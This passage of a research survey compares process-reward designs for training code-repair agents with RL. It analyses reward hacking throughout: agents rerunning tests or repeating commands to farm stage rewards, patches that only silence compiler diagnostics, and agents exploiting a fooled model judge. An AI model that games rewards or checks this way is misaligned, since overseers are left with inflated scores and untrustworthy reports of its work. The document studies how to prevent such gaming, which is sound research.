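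In code repair, the ratio would discourage tests whose value is unknown in advance, which debugging often requires. An agent that runs one informative test scores 1, but its score drops to 0.5 if it then runs an uninformative one.

### Changing the size of the update

Li and colleagues give the best evidence that training can favour verification without causing bonus farming. Their agent repairs C and C++ code that fails to compile, and it verifies its work by calling the compiler. A large language model, Kimi-K2.5, scores every step, but the reward does not include these scores.

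The reward depends only on the final code. It is 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles but doesn't match the intended repair, and 1 if it compiles and matches. GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per attempt in the usual way. The step scores then determine how much of the update goes to each step.

For an attempt with a positive advantage, the weight of step $i$ is its score divided by the average score:

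$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i}{\bar s}, \qquad \bar s = \frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score, from 0 to 1, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in that step. For an attempt with a negative advantage, the weight is $2-\alpha_i$, with a floor of 0.1 and a rescaling that keeps the average at 1. The steps that the judge scored lowest then receive most of the blame. Attempts whose code does not compile keep equal weights.

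Here is how the weights work for four steps of equal length, with invented scores.

| Step | Score | Weight, positive advantage | Weight, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Edit | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Read the file again | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Compile | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The agent can't earn a bonus by calling the compiler more often, because extra calls would not raise the attempt's reward or its standing against other attempts. But the scheme can still reinforce compiling. Suppose one attempt has an advantage of 1, another has −1, and both contain these four steps. Under ordinary GRPO, the two updates to the compile step roughly cancel. Under this scheme, they add up to 1.33 − 0.67, or about 0.67, in favour of compiling, even though compiling made no difference to the outcome.

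Unlike a fixed bonus, this preference weakens as compiler calls accumulate. If both attempts contained ten more compiler calls with the same score, the average score would rise and the net push for each call would fall to about 0.15. If every step were a compiler call, the net push would be zero.

### Results and controls for compile-error repair

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct on 1,110 compilation failures from an internal build system and evaluated it on 400 others. They first trained it without step scores, then continued training from that checkpoint in two runs, one with step scores and one without. Both runs used the same outcome reward, data and settings, including a cap of 50 steps.

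| | Without step scores | With step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| Final code compiles | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Average steps in evaluation | 23.50 | 17.02 |
| Training attempts that the agent ended itself | 79.3% | 84.2% |
| Training attempts that reached the cap | 2.7% | 1.4% |

If the agent had been farming the bonus, its attempts would have grown longer and more of them would have reached the 50-step limit. Instead, it took fewer steps and repaired more programs. The step totals don't show how many steps were compiler calls, but the agent averaged only 17 steps, so it cannot have been using up the limit on them.

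The two runs share a starting point, so a difference in earlier training cannot explain the gain. On the 400 evaluation tasks, the agent with step scores solved 36 that the other agent missed, and missed 16 that the other solved (paired test, p ≈ 0.006). The test accounts for the choice of tasks but not for randomness in training, so with one run per condition, some of the five-point gain could be luck.

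The comparison also does not show why the scores helped. The judge sees the reference repair when it scores each step, so the weights give the agent extra information about the right answer. But when Li and colleagues instead gave the model hints from the reference repair and trained it to match its own hinted predictions token by token, accuracy fell to about 35%. They did not add the step scores to the reward, which would have shown directly whether keeping them out prevented hacking. They also did not remove the instruction to score compiler calls highly, so its contribution is unknown.

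The environment also accepted a submission only after a successful compiler call, so the agent had a reason to compile anyway and less room to learn a habit of verification. In both runs, the system cut off attempts with extreme text repetition or more than five tool calls in one turn and penalised the final turn. These rules may have suppressed some forms of farming.

### Dependence on a model judge

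Kimi-K2.5 also judges whether a compiled patch matches the intended repair, both for the reward and in the final evaluation. An agent that learned to produce patches Kimi-K2.5 accepts would therefore score higher on the main measure, even if its repairs were no better.

Li and colleagues had human annotators check the judge's verdicts on 400 patches, half of which the judge had accepted. The annotators agreed with 90% of the verdicts. Of the remaining 40 patches, the judge had wrongly accepted 24 and wrongly rejected 16. Some of the wrongly accepted patches only suppressed the compiler diagnostic.

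The judge wrongly accepted patches from both agents at about the same rate. People reviewed 50 accepted patches from each and rejected five from the agent trained with step scores and six from the other. Correcting each agent's results for its error rate gives success rates of about 51% and 45%, so the advantage remains. But with only 50 patches per agent, these corrections are uncertain by a few percentage points.

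People checked only the verdicts on finished patches, not the step scores. Better final repairs suggest that the step scores were useful on average, but don't show that the judge detects wasteful compiler calls.

### Bounded stage rewards with penalties

*Lean4AgenticRL*, by Wang, Friedland and colleagues, does put process reward into the reward, and tries to keep it small. Their agent plans a task as a series of stages, such as reproducing a fault and verifying the fix. After the attempt, a mixture of program checks and language-model verdicts gives each stage $\beta = 1$ if the agent achieved the stage's goal and $\beta = -1$ if not. Every step in the stage then receives

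$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\beta & \text{if the attempt solves the task} \\ -1 + 0.2\,\beta & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A step in a failed attempt can therefore earn at most −0.8, even if the attempt completes every stage, while a step in a successful one earns at least 0.5.

The researchers added a penalty to stop the agent from rerunning tests just to satisfy the stage judge. It lowers a flagged step's reward to −1, unless the reward is already −1.2. The rules flag the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing or only print fixed text, and commands the agent repeats within a stage without changing anything in between. No rule adds reward, so the agent cannot gain reward by triggering them.

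| | Stage completed | Stage not completed | Flagged step, stage completed | Flagged step, stage not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

These rewards apply only when either none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do. In all other groups, every step receives just the outcome, 1 or −1. The bounds therefore matter in fewer groups than the formula suggests. They keep rewards for successes above those for failures only in groups where at least 75% but not all of the attempts succeed.

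When every attempt fails, process reward alone decides the update. The algorithm compares steps from the same stage across attempts and divides by their standard deviation. If four failed attempts each have one step in a stage and only one attempt completes the stage, the rewards are −0.8, −1.2, −1.2 and −1.2. The step in the completed stage gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only working repair in a group of four would get under ordinary GRPO. Reducing the factor of 0.2 would not change that advantage.

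This design is meant to provide a signal on tasks the agent has never solved, which a gate does not do. In one difficult terminal task, the agent failed at the first three checkpoints, but the share of completed stages rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6 before it succeeded. Relying on this signal is also the design's main weakness, because if the judge is wrong about a stage, nothing else in the group corrects the error.

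Even the penalties can fail to discourage reruns. Suppose one attempt runs the same test command three times and convinces the judge that it completed the stage. The two reruns are flagged, so its steps earn −0.8, −1 and −1. A second attempt takes three honest steps but doesn't complete the stage, earning −1.2 for each. The average is about −1.07, so the flagged reruns get a positive advantage of about 0.45, and training would reinforce them. The penalty discourages a rerun only when the average reward for the stage is above −1, for instance because enough other attempts completed it honestly.

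Wang, Friedland and colleagues tested the penalties by training Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without them. The agent solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues with the penalties and 49.4% without. When trained without them, it repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and filled its attempts with fixed printouts and repeated reading, which it almost never did when trained with them.

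Even the agent trained without penalties did better than the untrained model, which solved 44.0%. Hacking slowed the agent's improvement but did not destroy its ability to repair code, at least over 30 steps. A separate run with ordinary GRPO and outcome rewards alone improved for 15 steps, then fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20. Because that run also lacked the stage-by-stage comparison, it doesn't isolate the effect of process reward.

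An agent could still farm rewards by making a trivial edit between test runs, because the rule against repetition within a stage no longer applies once the agent has changed something. The judge also makes mistakes. A stronger language model disputed 4.84% of 5,912 stage verdicts. That rate is low, but RL can make a rare mistake common if the agent learns to trigger it.

### Partial credit for a local test

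In *ExecCritic*, the system, rather than the repair agent, handles testing. It chooses one test before the repair begins, runs it after each patch, and returns the output. The agent can't change the test and gets no reward for running it. In training, the test comes from the task's official tests, but the agent never sees the test's code.

| Final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid, or changes a test | 0 |
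| Fails the local test | 0.1 |
| Passes the local test but not all the official ones | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes everything on the first attempt | 1.5 |

The agent can revise its patch up to five times, and the episode ends as soon as the local test passes. The agent therefore can't earn more reward by retesting a patch that has already passed.

Partial credit can still reinforce a patch that passes the local test without fixing the fault. When none of four attempts fixes the fault but one passes the local test, the rewards are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the patch that passes the local test gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only working repair in a group of four would get. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, that patch gets 0.075, compared with 1.05 for a repair that works the first time while the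 other three attempts fail the local test.

The larger reward for success on the first attempt is meant to discourage another possible habit, submitting an unfinished patch and waiting for feedback. When the researchers trained without this larger reward, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved on the first attempt fell from 68.3% to 66.4%, and the share solved after revision fell from 72.6% to 71.4%. They did not test the 0.1 and 0.2 rewards separately.

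Li and colleagues tested partial credit for code that only compiles. The agent repaired 48.0% of the 400 evaluation tasks with partial credit and 47.5% without it, a difference of two tasks. Partial credit also needs to be combined with a larger reward for correct repairs. When they rewarded compilation alone, the share of code that compiled jumped early and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs did not improve.

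ExecCritic's main weakness is that it relies on a good local test. Feedback from tests written by the untrained model lowered the original repair agent's success rate from 61.2% to 57.3%, because the agent revised its patches to satisfy incorrect tests. Training on generated tests instead of official ones, where a correct patch that fails an incorrect test receives a reward of only 0.1, also lowered the final success rate, from 72.6% to 70.9%.

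### The designs compared

| Design | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gating (Fan and colleagues) | Beat plain addition and a soft gate when writing code | No signal when all attempts fail; allows padding if bonuses accumulate |
| Share of helpful tool calls (Wang, Xing and colleagues) | About one call per question at every weight tested, on image questions | Discourages exploratory calls |
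| Step scores as update weights (Li and colleagues) | More repairs in fewer steps, from the same checkpoint | One run per condition; the judge's step scores are unchecked |
| Bounded stage rewards with penalties (Wang, Friedland and colleagues) | Penalties added 6.6 points and nearly eliminated repetition | A fooled judge controls the update when all attempts fail |
| Partial credit for a fixed test (*ExecCritic*) | The full system solved more issues; no separate test of the partial credit | Mistaken tests misdirect repairs |

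The percentages in these experiments can't be used to rank the designs, because the models, tasks and starting abilities all differ. The most useful missing experiment would compare adding step scores to the reward, gating them, and using them only as update weights, with the same scores and repair task each time. Fan and colleagues compared gating with addition, but for writing code rather than repairing it, and Li and colleagues compared update weights with a baseline that used no step scores.

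None of these teams tried to contain the exploit under the reward most likely to cause it, an explicit bonus for each test run. None of them varied the agent's initial success rate, which should determine when a gate is too strict. No shared comparison on code repair includes potential-based shaping, minimum-based credit, decaying weights or half reward for attempts cut off at the cap.

A first test could add a gate to the reward that made Wheeler and Lofwall's small controllers collapse. This would take few resources, but the result might not apply to a language model that learns to repair the code itself.
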